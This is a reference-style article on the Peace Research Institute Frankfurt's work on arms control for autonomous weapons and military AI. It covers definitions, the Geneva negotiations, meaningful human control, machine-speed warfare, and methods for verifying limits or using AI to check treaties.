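# Peace Research Institute Frankfurt: arms control for military AI and autonomous weapons

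## The institute and the problem it works on

The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) is a German institute that studies the causes of war and political violence and the conditions for peace. The state of Hesse set it up in 1970 as a foundation under public law and funds it jointly with the federal government. In 2009 it joined the Leibniz Association, an umbrella body for publicly funded research institutes outside the universities. It took its present German name in 2023, according to its press release *Technologien, die Erkenntnisse für die Sicherheitspolitik liefern* (2026). Older publications use the abbreviation of its previous name, Hessische Stiftung Friedens- und Konfliktforschung (HSFK). Part of its research is on how states could agree to limit weapons that depend on robotics and artificial intelligence (AI).

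PRIF had 112 staff in 2025, according to *Facts and Figures*, part of its annual review. The political scientist Nicole Deitelhoff is executive director. Her deputy, Christopher Daase, also heads the International Security department, which includes the work on weapons technology. The Hessian science ministry supplied about €7.2 million of the 2025 budget, and about €5.8 million more came from third parties for specific projects. Military AI is a small part of PRIF's work. It is not among the ten subjects that PRIF lists as its most frequent in the media that year, and the war in Ukraine leads that list by a wide margin.

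### The researchers and the CNTR cluster

Niklas Schörnig (spelled Schoernig in some English publications) is the central figure in this strand. He is a political scientist and economist who wrote his doctoral thesis at PRIF on American defence industrial policy in the 1990s. He became a senior research fellow in 2005, according to an author biography in his teaching unit *Emerging Technologies*. He once headed a PRIF group on "Emerging Technology, Order and Stability", and The Portobello Bookshop's undated author page *Thomas Reinhold* still lists him as head of that group. His present group, Emerging Disruptive Technologies, dates from 2023. "Disruptive" here means able to upset the existing order of power, for instance by letting a weaker military overtake a stronger one. PRIF's *Cluster for Natural and Technical Science Arms Control Research (CNTR)* lists Christian Reuter, a computer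 scientist at the Technical University of Darmstadt, as the group's other leader.

Thomas Reinhold, also a computer scientist, works in the same group on cyber operations, AI and how states might limit both. He and Schörnig edited a book on AI and arms control in 2022, and both wrote for a yearbook on AI and global security that PRIF (2025) announced that November. Schörnig still held his post in May 2026, the date of his author biography for a second teaching unit, which he co-wrote. There is weaker evidence that Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan, a specialist in humanitarian law and military robotics, currently works at PRIF. University of Giessen's *Dr. Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan* describes her as a senior researcher there, but the profile has no date. Before she came to Frankfurt, she headed the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), which the German Foreign Office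 funded, and what she wrote there is iPRAW's work rather than PRIF's.

The yearbook, the *CNTR Monitor*, is named after the Cluster for Natural and Technical Science Arms Control Research (CNTR), which PRIF runs with the Technical University of Darmstadt and the Justus Liebig University in Giessen. CNTR's premise is that political scientists cannot judge limits on new weapons without help from physicists, chemists and computer scientists. The cluster began in 2023 with two research groups, Schörnig and Reuter's group and another on biological and chemical weapons. A third, on nuclear verification, followed under the physicist Malte Göttsche, who took up a joint professorship at PRIF and the Darmstadt university in 2024.

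The Foreign Office first agreed to fund CNTR until December 2026; PRIF now gives the period as 2023 to 2027. Money from Hesse is meant to make the arrangement permanent. PRIF's *Verwendungsnachweis 2025* (2026), a financial statement, records €992,000 from the state for this purpose in 2025, of which roughly €163,000 went on staff and materials for the Emerging Disruptive Technologies group. This paid for one full-time research post, a part-time one and some student help, on top of what the Foreign Office funds. The group is small, and one of its sponsors is the ministry that represents Germany in the international talks on autonomous weapons. This connection gives the researchers a hearing with the German government, but it is also a reason to be careful about treating agreement between their advice and German policy as independent confirmation of either.

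### What arms control is for

Arms control means agreed limits on the possession, development or use of weapons. In 1961 the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave it three aims that textbooks still repeat: to prevent war, to limit the damage if it happens, and to reduce the cost of preparing for it. Arms control differs from disarmament. As Mölling and Schütz (2019) point out in *German Leadership in Arms Control*, its main purpose was always to lower the risk of war by making military plans more transparent and restricting destabilising options, rather than to get rid of weapons.

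Crisis stability means that neither side has a strong reason to strike first or act in haste. Europe had too little of it in the early 1980s. The Soviet Union had deployed SS-20 missiles against Western Europe, and the American Pershing II missiles that arrived in West Germany from 1983 could reach the western Soviet Union in roughly ten minutes. A government with ten minutes to assess a radar warning may choose to fire before confirming that the warning is real.

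The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 removed that danger. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and destroyed 2,692 of them. Each government told the other how many missiles it had and where they were, then sent inspectors to count the other's missiles and watch their destruction. Checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it is called verification. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of violations.

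Governments can also reduce mistrust without giving up any weapons, through confidence-building measures such as notifications, visits and exchanges of data. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, European states agreed to announce large military manoeuvres three weeks ahead, so that nobody would mistake an exercise for the start of an invasion.

Both kinds of measure provide time and information, whereas militaries want AI largely because it is fast. PRIF Blog's *Emerging Technologies* (2026), based on a workshop the institute held that summer, argues that arms control produces crisis stability mainly by slowing decisions down and helping adversaries communicate, while AI speeds decisions up and multiplies the available targets. The article describes arms control in general as "at best, in a coma", with the bodies that monitor chemical weapons and nuclear material among the few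 exceptions. It mainly blames politics, above all American disinterest after 2001 and Russian treaty violations followed by the invasion of Ukraine. It names technology as a secondary cause. Drone designs that once took years to replace now change within weeks, faster than any treaty negotiation can move.

### From remote control to weapons that choose their targets

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Schoernig and Sauer (2025), in *Emerging Disruptive Technologies*, an online unit for an EU-funded course that PRIF produces, argue that this describes a function, not a type of weapon. (Frank Sauer is a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich.) They divide an attack into five steps: finding a possible target, fixing its position and identity, tracking it, selecting it for attack, and engaging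 it. Machines already do much of the first three in many weapons. Autonomy in the sense that matters for law and ethics begins when a machine also performs the last two, which diplomats call the critical functions. On this view, it makes no difference whether a weapon is called "automatic" or "autonomous", because what matters is what it attacks and in what circumstances.

The American MQ-1 Predator was remotely controlled. It flew reconnaissance over the Balkans in the 1990s and later carried missiles, but a crew at a distant ground station steered it by satellite and decided when to fire. The X-47B, an unarmed US Navy test aircraft, could take off from a carrier, land on it and refuel in the air by itself. An aircraft can therefore be highly autonomous in flight without having any autonomy in attack.

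Decision-support systems are software that analyses data and proposes targets or actions to a human, who decides. They are not autonomous weapons by the definition above, though the human's role can become very small. Schoernig and Sauer give the example of a simulated attack on a ship that General David Goldfein, then head of the US Air Force, presented at a Dubai air show in 2019. A satellite found the ship, machines passed the data from one to the next, and the only human decision was to have a destroyer fire.

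Automatic missile defence crossed the line decades ago. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun on warships that shoots down incoming missiles. Once the crew has switched it to automatic mode, it detects and selects targets and fires without waiting for approval, because a sailor would be too slow. Few people object to this. Schoernig and Sauer do not, because the targets are munitions rather than people and the crew can confine the system to a small space and a short time.

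The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, goes further. It is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area, detects radar signals and dives into their source. The people who launch it choose the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar, and they do not know who will be near it. The hardest cases are weapons that would use image recognition to pick out vehicles or people in places where civilians also live. According to Schoernig and Sauer, few if any specialists believe that a machine can yet reliably tell a combatant from a civilian, since that depends on context and social meaning.

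Military pressure is mostly toward greater autonomy. A remotely piloted aircraft needs a near-constant radio link, which an enemy can detect or jam. Over long distances the signal can take seconds to arrive, and the operator then needs more time to think and respond. An aircraft that works without the link avoids both problems, so an armed force that already owns remotely piloted drones has a standing military reason to let them finish an attack on their own.

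### Why nobody can count autonomy

The INF Treaty worked because it banned large objects with a recognizable shape. A missile's range depends on its size, engine and fuel, which nobody can change overnight. Missiles also need factories, launchers and bases that satellites can photograph. If an inspector finds no missiles, there will still be none a month later.

None of this holds for autonomy. A drone with a camera, a processor, a radio and an explosive charge can run a program that sends pictures to an operator and waits for a command, or one that compares the pictures with a stored target profile and attacks when they match. The airframe, sensors and warhead are the same in both cases, so an observer cannot tell which program the drone is running by watching it fly or even by taking apart its hardware. The presence of a radio doesn't settle the question, since a drone that can receive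 orders may also be able to attack without them. Reading the program would help only until the owner changed it. A government could easily install the first program on a thousand drones before an inspection and replace it with the second afterwards.

The older methods have dealt with hidden properties before, so the contrast with missiles is not absolute. From the 1970s a single missile could carry several nuclear warheads under its nose cone, where no satellite could see them. American and Soviet negotiators agreed that if one side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them. A similar rule for drones would count each one that *could* attack autonomously as one that does. But it would cover a great many drones, because a camera and a modest processor are enough for at least a crude version of autonomous attack, and ordinary commercial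 drones have both.

This is the problem of dual use, meaning that the same technology serves civilian and military purposes. The arms industry led weapons innovation during the Cold War, but much of the relevant computing, AI and robotics now comes from civilian firms, according to PRIF Blog. Many of the one-way attack drones in Ukraine are converted consumer quadcopters. A numerical limit on everything that might become an autonomous weapon would restrict a lot of civilian trade, while a limit on declared autonomous weapons would constrain only the states that declare them honestly. PRIF describes numerical limits as "difficult or virtually impossible to implement" for all the technologies that Schörnig's group studies.

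Drones have been hard to regulate even with rules based on physical quantities. Russia held that the INF Treaty's ban on missiles should also cover long-range uncrewed aircraft, and the United States rejected this. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal understanding among 35 states, most of them Western, restricts exports most tightly for systems that can carry 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. In 2020 the United States decided to treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour more leniently, whatever their payload and range. These disputes were about where to draw a line, using properties of the aircraft that both sides could measure. Autonomy has no comparable measure, which is why later PRIF work turns to records of how a weapon was used.

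### The forum in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its rules are set out in protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, and states can add new ones. Scientists and then a coalition of campaign groups pressed states to take up the subject, and talks on "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS) began in 2014. Schoernig and Sauer remark that neither adjective fits very well, because force that does not kill can also be unacceptable and "autonomy" suggests a machine that reflects on what it does. Much of the debate has been about "meaningful human control", the proposed requirement that a human understand, decide on and answer for each use of force.

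The more than 120 parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. This rule keeps the major military powers in the negotiations, and a ban that none of them joined would not cover most of the relevant weapons. But it also lets the states with the most advanced programmes limit any agreement to what they will accept. For this reason, supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions eventually negotiated separate treaties outside the CCW, concluded in 1997 and 2008 without the United States, Russia or China.

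People who think the CCW can still regulate autonomous weapons point to its ban on blinding lasers. In 1995 its parties agreed by consensus, on humanitarian grounds, to a protocol that forbids the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Prototypes existed, and one such weapon was on offer for export, but armies did not yet use them widely or depend on them.

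The ban on blinding lasers is a doubtful precedent for autonomous weapons. Schoernig and Sauer call these lasers an exotic niche capability that states could give up without seeing any military disadvantage, whereas many armed forces compare weapon autonomy to the change from the horse to the combustion engine. The laser protocol also has no inspections. It could manage without them because a government would have gained little by cheating, but one that secretly kept its drones' targeting software might gain a great deal.

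## From armed drones to military AI: the institute's arguments since 2006

### War without casualties

PRIF's work on robotic weapons grew out of research on how democracies fight. Democracies have almost never gone to war with one another, although they often fight other states. A common explanation goes back to Immanuel Kant, who expected people to be cautious about starting a war if they had to suffer its hardships themselves. Voters notice when soldiers die, so an elected government has a reason to look for ways of fighting that put few of its own troops at risk.

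Schörnig and Lembcke (2006), in *The Vision of War without Casualties*, looked for this motive by comparing 587 advertisements for weapon systems from Western-style democracies in fifteen volumes of *Jane's International Defence Review*, a trade magazine. Avoiding casualties was an important selling point, and it became more important after the Cold War, even after they controlled for the other main factors in the debate. Advertisements are good evidence of what manufacturers thought defence ministries wanted to hear, but weaker evidence of what the ministries bought, and they don't show whether safer weapons made governments readier to fight. The sample contains no advertisers from autocracies, so it cannot show that the motive is specific to democracies.

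Schörnig (2010) then applied the idea to drones in *Robot Warriors*, a PRIF report. He counted more than 45 states that had drones or were developing them. Any armed force can use drones for dirty, dull or dangerous work. Western governments had a further reason to want them, because losses in Iraq and Afghanistan were worrying voters and drones made it easier to keep a campaign going. Schörnig wanted these governments to seek limits while they still had the technological lead and could set the terms. He doubted that they would, since even Germany, usually an advocate of arms control, was joining the rush to acquire drones.

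Sauer and Schörnig (2012) made the argument most fully in *Killer drones*. Both were members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of experts critical of such weapons. They point out that Kant expected citizens to be cautious about war, which leaves open what citizens will do if war places little burden on them. A democracy that avoids wars because it dislikes losses may be willing to enter one in which it expects few.

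This applies mainly to wars of choice, such as humanitarian interventions. Voters accept heavy losses when they believe their country's survival is at stake. In a distant conflict with no clear measure of victory, losses without visible progress can turn the public against the mission, and the government may then end it before it achieves its purpose. Schörnig had called this the "casualty trap" in 2009. Governments can try to avoid it by hiring private military companies, or by bombing from the air while local allies fight on the ground, but both methods had produced mixed results. Drones looked better because they seemed cheaper than crewed aircraft, kept their operators out of reach, and could circle for hours until a small, precise strike would satisfy the law of war.

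Sauer and Schörnig expected much of this to backfire. A single Predator or its larger successor, the Reaper, needed as many as 170 people to launch, control and repair it and to handle its pictures. Rivals could copy a proven design for much less than its inventors had spent. China began with copies of existing drones and by 2010 was displaying around 25 models at arms shows. War also became easier to start. In 2011 White House lawyers argued that President Obama did not need authorisation from Congress for the air campaign in Libya, in part because no American ground troops were involved and so no American lives were at risk. Most of the aircraft over Libya had pilots, however, so this example of a legal restraint weakening is better evidence about fighting from a distance in general than about drones.

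### From remote control to autonomy

Casualty aversion explains why a government would want remotely controlled weapons, but getting to autonomous ones takes further steps. Remote control protects the crew but makes the aircraft depend on a slow and vulnerable radio link. Engineers can reduce this dependence by letting the aircraft do more by itself. The operator then changes from pilot to supervisor, watching several aircraft and intervening if something goes wrong. Once an opponent has automated too, the supervisor's reaction time is the slowest part of the system, and a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. Sauer and Schörnig summarized this as "autonomy begets autonomy" and thought it only a matter of time before armed robots arrived on the battlefield.

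Only the beginning of this chain concerns democracy, and the evidence for it is modest. In 2011 a standard military handbook listed 34 states as owning medium or heavy drones, and 24 of them were democracies. But by the same index of democracy, somewhat more than half of all states were democracies at the time, and these were richer on average. Sauer and Schörnig reply that money cannot be the whole explanation, because even the United States has to choose what to buy. In 2004 its army gave up the fast and stealthy Comanche helicopter in favour of drones that were slow and easy to detect. This choice shows that the army valued drones, but not that voters were the reason.

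Non-democracies have since built the same weapons. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, describes Jiu Tian, a Chinese aircraft that can carry 100 autonomous drones and has a range of 6,400 kilometres. China has also tested several kinds of drone swarm, in which the aircraft coordinate their movements. Armed groups have used drones in at least nine African countries. Neither the Chinese government nor these groups face voters who might punish them for casualties.

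Ukraine is a harder case for the theory because it has automated quickly while fighting for survival, when voters in a democracy should tolerate heavy losses and the pressure to automate should be weak. AI World's *Military AI and governance* (2026) summarises Bondar's field study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. People still choose the targets, and software guides the drone over the last 100 to 1,000 metres. The reported rate of successful engagement rose from 10–20% to roughly 70–80%, and Ukraine wanted half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, up from less than 0.5%. These figures come from Ukrainian data and interviews with operators, so they may be flattering. Still, onboard guidance is useful where jamming cuts the link to the operator, and that reason to automate has little to do with public opinion.

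Casualty aversion therefore helps explain who bought drones early, but jamming and the advantage of speed better explain why so many others are now automating them. Sauer and Schörnig partly foresaw this, since they expected authoritarian states to catch up by concentrating resources on proven designs. This means self-restraint by democracies, which both early publications hoped for, could not solve the problem by itself.

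Some of what they reported about AI in 2012 is now out of date. They cited critics who thought software could not tell civilians from combatants, or weigh civilian deaths against a military advantage, because nobody could turn such judgements into code. These critics had in mind programs whose rules a person writes. Engineers now train systems on examples instead, and these systems interpret images and text without explicit rules for each case. Suckau (2024), who later contributed to the *CNTR Monitor*, judged high levels of autonomy in military ground vehicles unlikely in the medium term. That forecast also predates two years of very fast progress in AI.

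The argument about responsibility, which Sauer and Schörnig take from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, has aged better. If a machine can act in ways that neither its designer nor its commander could foresee, punishing either of them seems unjust, and punishing the machine is pointless. Sauer and Schörnig doubt that this can be solved by treating the weapon as a mere instrument and holding the commander responsible for whatever it does, because the military point of autonomy is to let the machine respond to situations its commander did not anticipate. The problem gets worse if more capable machines are also harder to predict.

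### Human control as a principle of law

By 2017 diplomats in Geneva had discussed autonomous weapons for three years without agreeing on a definition. In *How to Regulate Autonomous Weapons*, Elvira Rosert (2017) proposed writing a duty of human control into law. PRIF published the paper in its Spotlight series, and its announcement described Rosert as a junior professor at the University of Hamburg and the city's Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy. She had previously worked at PRIF for many years.

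Rosert supported calls for a ban on killer robots. She also wanted states to adopt a new principle of international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, that would require meaningful human control over lethal weapons. The existing principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects, and proportionality forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm for the military advantage they bring. Unlike these principles, which concern the result of an attack, a duty of human control would concern how the decision to attack is made, so an attack could violate it even if it killed only enemy soldiers.

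The case for a principle rests largely on the difficulty of defining which weapons a ban should cover. A ban on all autonomous weapons would include naval guns such as Phalanx, which few governments would give up. If the ban made exceptions, manufacturers would design weapons to fit them. A principle sets out what people must do whenever they use force, whatever the technology. It would still apply to a weapon that nobody had thought of when the negotiators met, and to a human who approves targets that software has proposed. A ban is easier to understand and violations of it are easier to see, which is a reason to want both.

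States could make such an idea legally binding in several ways. They could add a protocol to the CCW, but this needs consensus. They could negotiate a separate treaty, as they did in 1977 when they set out distinction and proportionality in an addition to the Geneva Conventions. They could also start with a political declaration and put the requirement into their military manuals and weapons reviews. If enough of them did so consistently, and because they thought the law required it, the rule could become customary law and bind states that had never signed anything. This last route avoids a veto in Geneva, but it is slow, and a state that objects persistently from the beginning is usually not bound.

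### Is "meaningful" too vague?

Critics of meaningful control say that the principle only moves the dispute from the word "autonomous" to the word "meaningful". Pilots often bomb coordinates that other people have chosen and checked, and may never see the target themselves. If such a pilot has meaningful control, the principle seems to require very little. If not, it would forbid much ordinary air warfare, and no major air force would accept it. Defenders can answer that the pilot shares control with everyone who plans and approves the attack, but it becomes harder to say who had enough control as more people share it.

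The term "meaningful human control" may also do harm by making weapons seem acceptable. Anna-Katharina Ferl, a doctoral researcher at PRIF from 2019, published "Imagining Meaningful Human Control: Autonomous Weapons and the (De-)Legitimisation of Future Warfare" in the journal *Global Society* in 2023. The "(De-)" in the title fits the problem well, because a demand for human control can make weapons that lack it unacceptable, but it can also make almost any weapon acceptable once a person is involved somewhere in the process.

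Reports from Gaza support this worry. Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* discusses Lavender and Gospel, which Israel reportedly used to propose targets. These programs count as decision-support systems because a human has to approve each target. Outsiders do not know how often the humans reject a proposal or whether they understand how the software arrived at it. Project Ploughshares fears "rubber-stamping", in which people approve almost everything. A government could then describe its attacks as human decisions, which would be formally true.

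The best reply is that the law of war already depends on terms that are not precisely defined. No treaty sets the number of civilian deaths that counts as "excessive", yet military lawyers apply the word to particular attacks, and courts have sometimes convicted people under such rules. States could make "meaningful" more precise in a similar way. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) asks that the speed and scale of operations stay within the cognitive capacities of the systems' users. This raises answerable questions about how many targets one officer approves in an hour, what information the officer sees, and how many proposals the officer rejects.

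That reply deals with vagueness better than with legitimacy. A government that wants to keep its weapons will prefer an interpretation of "meaningful" that all of them satisfy, and will be reluctant to publish figures suggesting that some do not. The principle would restrain governments only if it ruled out some systems that armed forces now want.

### More than killer robots

The Geneva talks covered only weapons that attack without a human decision. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military: More than Killer Robots* (Schörnig 2018) argued that this left out many of the ways AI was changing armed forces. Software already analysed far more information than a crew could. The German navy's Sachsen-class frigates, for example, can track more than 1,000 aircraft and missiles at once, up to 400 kilometres away. These ships are not considered autonomous weapons, but their officers act on a picture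 of the situation that a computer has assembled.

Schörnig was mainly concerned about a cycle in which fighting keeps getting faster. Networks and computers speed up fighting and supply more data, so commanders have more to consider and less time to decide. To keep up, they hand more tasks to computers, which speeds up the fighting again. In a crisis, nobody may have time to question what the screen shows. This undermines stability between opponents, and Schörnig noted that arms control had good reasons for trying to slow critical processes down. He also warned that relying more on software leads to more unexpected behaviour and gives an enemy more ways to manipulate it.

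Schörnig's argument extends the one from 2012, which was mostly about weapons, to planning and analysis. It would hold even if a human fired every shot. It may also persuade governments that do not accept the ethical case against autonomous weapons, since losing control of a crisis is bad for them too. Schörnig still supported a ban, and wanted states to redouble their efforts and bring in industry representatives who had spoken out against autonomous weapons. He also mentioned that AI could help inspectors detect treaty violations.

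*Unmanned Systems* (Schörnig, 2019), a chapter in a volume on information technology and peace, presents the "robotic revolution" as a challenge for arms control. Christian Reuter, who now co-leads Schörnig's group, edited the volume. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the diplomatic debate did not expand from autonomous weapons to targeting, planning and intelligence analysis until 2023. SIPRI also reports that the wars in Gaza and Ukraine drew particular attention to decision-support systems in 2025.

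### Combat at machine speed

The *CNTR Monitor 2025* returned to the subject of acceleration in a chapter titled "Warfare at Machine Speed". By then, armed forces were already using AI in combat. In PRIF's announcement, co-editor Malte Göttsche complained that gloomy visions of fully automated war often dominate the debate, and said the yearbook would look at technology already in use or about to be. PEASEC, Reuter's research group in Darmstadt, lists finding and selecting targets, planning missions and logistics among current uses, and repeats the warning that AI can cause instability by speeding up military operations.

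Faster target selection can reduce the time for checking each target. Suppose an officer needs twenty minutes to compare a proposed target with recent pictures, look for civilians nearby and ask a colleague about anything odd. The officer can then check 24 targets in an eight-hour shift. If new software proposes 240, the officer can spend two minutes on each or leave nine out of ten unexamined. Commanders could assign nine more officers, but they probably bought the software to avoid adding staff. With two minutes per target, a human still approves every attack but has little chance of noticing a mistake.

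Faster military operations leave states less time to de-escalate. If one side can detect and destroy a target within minutes, the other cannot safely wait to find out whether a troop movement is an exercise. Telephoning the opposing government, consulting allies and discovering that a sensor was wrong all take time. Each side may shorten its own procedures because it expects the other to do so. The short flight times of the missiles of the early 1980s caused a similar problem, but with military AI the pressure also comes from the speed of analysis and command.

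Gaza and Ukraine raise different concerns. In Gaza, the concern is how many targets Lavender and Gospel proposed and how carefully anyone examined them. In Ukraine, a person picks the target, but once the software has taken over and the link is gone, nobody can call the drone back if a civilian appears. The drone's short final flight limits this danger, and a longer one would increase it. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, a paper from the European policy think tank cep, examines whether human control works under operational conditions. Anselm Küsters warns in it that "control quickly turns into dependence" and wants binding procedures that others can verify. His co-author, Niël Henk Conradie, adds that avoiding targeting errors saves resources and protects a country's credibility, so safeguards also have military value.

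There are also serious arguments for military AI. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits AI with improving the quality of command decisions as well as their speed. According to the Global Challenges Foundation, supporters of decision-support systems say the technology could reduce casualties and make targeting more accurate. Better information can prevent errors. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and better software might have recognised the reflection. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm because an attack with so few missiles made no sense to him, and having a few minutes to think helped him reach that judgement.

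The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argued in March 2026 that using AI does not by itself raise or lower the threshold for nuclear war. It said escalation depends on what an attack does on the ground. This fairly corrects the idea that AI is destabilising wherever it appears, but the think tank also concedes that speed and opacity leave more room for error. An attack launched in error would still have effects on the ground, so it could still lead to escalation.

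Much of the disagreement is about what commanders do with the time that AI saves. If software does an hour's analysis in a minute, they could spend the other 59 minutes checking the result. They may well do that in peacetime or against a much weaker enemy, but they have a strong incentive to act sooner against an equal who might strike first. Schörnig's cycle is therefore most convincing for crises between well-armed states, and less so for wars like the one in Gaza, where one side could safely slow down.

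Slowing down would be the natural remedy, and nuclear policy offers a model. A state that stores its warheads apart from its missiles needs time to put them together, which gives others a chance to talk. For conventional weapons, governments could agree on a minimum time for human review before certain kinds of attack, or rule out attacks based only on a computer's recommendation. Such rules would suit both sides in a crisis, but a state that waited while its opponent did not could lose badly. Each would want to verify that the other was waiting, and a pause in a targeting procedure is much harder to inspect than a stored warhead.

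## Verification: limiting AI and using AI to check agreements, 2022 to 2026

Reinhold and Schörnig took up the inspection problem in a book they edited in 2022, *Armament, Arms Control and Artificial Intelligence*. Its subtitle describes machine learning as "Janus-faced". AI could make many classical arms control instruments less effective or even useless, but it could also enable new ways of checking agreements. The book covers AI both as something for states to limit and as a tool for verifying limits on other weapons.

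Both ideas predate 2022. A 1987 SIPRI volume on AI and arms included a chapter on AI as an arms control tool, according to *Arms control and EDT*, the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's teaching text on emerging disruptive technologies. PRIF's 2019 paper *Machine Learning-powered AI in Arms Control*, by Nico Lück, covered both AI in weapons and AI for verification. Two governments could in principle have read the hand-written rules of 1980s AI programs together, but a modern neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read in this way. This makes it harder to inspect inside a weapon and harder for rivals to accept as an inspection tool.

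### What could states limit?

Reinhold's own chapter, "Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence", is about limiting AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the American think tank CNAS, calls a ban on all military AI likely infeasible because the technology is so widely available. Negotiators would have to limit something narrower, such as the software, its training data, the computers it needs, the functions of a weapon, or the way soldiers use it.

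If two states agreed that their drones may carry only approved targeting software, an inspector could check a drone by computing a hash of its program, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. If the hash matches that of the approved version, the drone has the approved program at that moment, but the owner could still swap it after the inspection.

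Approving the program in the first place is also difficult. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares the problem with one that inspectors solved under the INF Treaty. The banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming from the warheads to tell them apart. Trained experts on either side could check that measurement against an objective standard. Methods for working out what happens inside neural networks do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Governments would also hesitate to hand over the program, because an enemy who knows how it recognises a tank can work out how to disguise one.

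Limits on training data would be even harder to check. Satellites can't detect the copying of data, and many useful pictures come from civilian sources or ordinary reconnaissance. A strict limit could also hinder verification, since the same pictures of missile launchers can train a program to attack launchers or to count them for a treaty.

Computing hardware looks more promising because it is physical. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could count the chips and measure the power, but they would not know whether the chips were training a chatbot or a system for planning battles. Most of the owners are also private companies with secrets to protect. Hardware limits would suit large planning systems much better than small weapons. They would miss drones, for example,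 because the software that steers a drone over its last kilometre runs on a cheap circuit board and takes little computing power to train.

States could instead limit functions, for example by forbidding weapons that select people as targets without a human decision. The inspecting side could ask for a demonstration, and the host would show the weapon waiting for an order. But a demonstration can hardly prove that a weapon lacks a capability, because the host chooses which mode to show.

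### Showing that a human gave the order

All these checks concern what a state has. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists outside PRIF, proposed checking how it had carried out attacks. When an operator ordered an attack, the control station would record what the operator saw and did, and when. The state would keep this record secret but send its hash to an international body. If someone later suspected that a machine had attacked by itself, the body could ask to see the record of that attack and compute the hash again. A match would show that nobody had changed the record since the state sent the hash.

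This is the most convincing of the proposals for autonomous weapons. It deals with secrecy, since a hash reveals nothing useful about the record and the state has to open only the files on disputed attacks. It also makes reprogramming less important, because even if a drone can attack autonomously, its owner has to show that a human made the decision in a particular attack.

But the hash proves only that a record is unchanged, not that it was true to begin with. A state could forge the record before sending the hash. A deadline of a few minutes would make this harder, though less so now that software can generate convincing video. Cameras could add a cryptographic signature to their pictures as they take them, but then the other side would have to trust the cameras.

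The scheme also depends on somebody noticing the attack and knowing whose weapon it was. In a war with thousands of drones, a government can deny that a particular one was its own. If the link to a drone fails after the operator has picked a target, the record shows the operator's choice but may not show what the drone hit.

Even an honest record may show only that an officer pressed a button. Critics suspect such "rubber-stamping", or approval without real review, in Gaza. The records would help detect it, which goes beyond their original purpose, because they would contain the time spent on each target and the number of proposals the officer rejected. An inspector who found 240 approvals in one shift would have good evidence of weak human control without having to understand the software.

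### AI as an inspector's assistant

Schörnig (2022) examines how AI could help with verification in *Artificial Intelligence as an Arms Control Tool*. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium cites this chapter for several uses that researchers are testing. Software can compare satellite images taken at different times to show where a base has grown, search publicly available pictures for signs that a facility is operating, or help seismologists distinguish nuclear tests from natural tremors. Other programs search trade data for purchases that suggest a weapons programme, and translation software could help inspectors read large numbers of foreign documents.

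People who do this work seem to welcome help from AI. In an internal poll at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, 86% of respondents were very or somewhat confident that AI could help with surveillance. The agency reported this in 2020, when image recognition was much weaker than it is now. The poll measured only expectations, not how often a program would be right.

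Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare, as an invented example shows. Suppose inspectors have 100,000 satellite images, 10 of which show a real violation, and their detector catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless images. On average, it will flag 9.5 of the 10 violations and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless images, so roughly 99 of every 100 alarms will be false.

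The system still saves a lot of work. At 15 minutes per image, one analyst would need 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of work, to look at all 100,000 images, but only about 250 hours to look at the 1,010 alarms. However, a single alarm provides almost no grounds for accusing another government.

Human inspectors would therefore have to examine the alarms before anyone acted on them, and they could not visit every site. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, for example, allowed each side only 18 on-site inspections a year. A second, independent source could reduce the number of alarms to check. If a radar satellite had the same error rates as the first detector but its errors were independent, about 10 false alarms would remain alongside 9 real violations. In practice the two would often make the same mistakes, since a good decoy may fool both.

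If the detector's errors are independent, there is also about a 40% chance that it misses at least one of the 10 violations. Inspectors can make it more sensitive, but then they get more false alarms. They should also keep checking some images that it did not flag, or a cheater will only have to evade the detector.

### Training data and trust between rivals

Real violations are rare, so there are few pictures of them to train the program on. Engineers can add simulated pictures or examples from other countries, but the program may then do badly where the buildings or weather are different. A state that knows which features the program uses to detect violations can also hide those features, so good results on old cases may not carry over to new ones.

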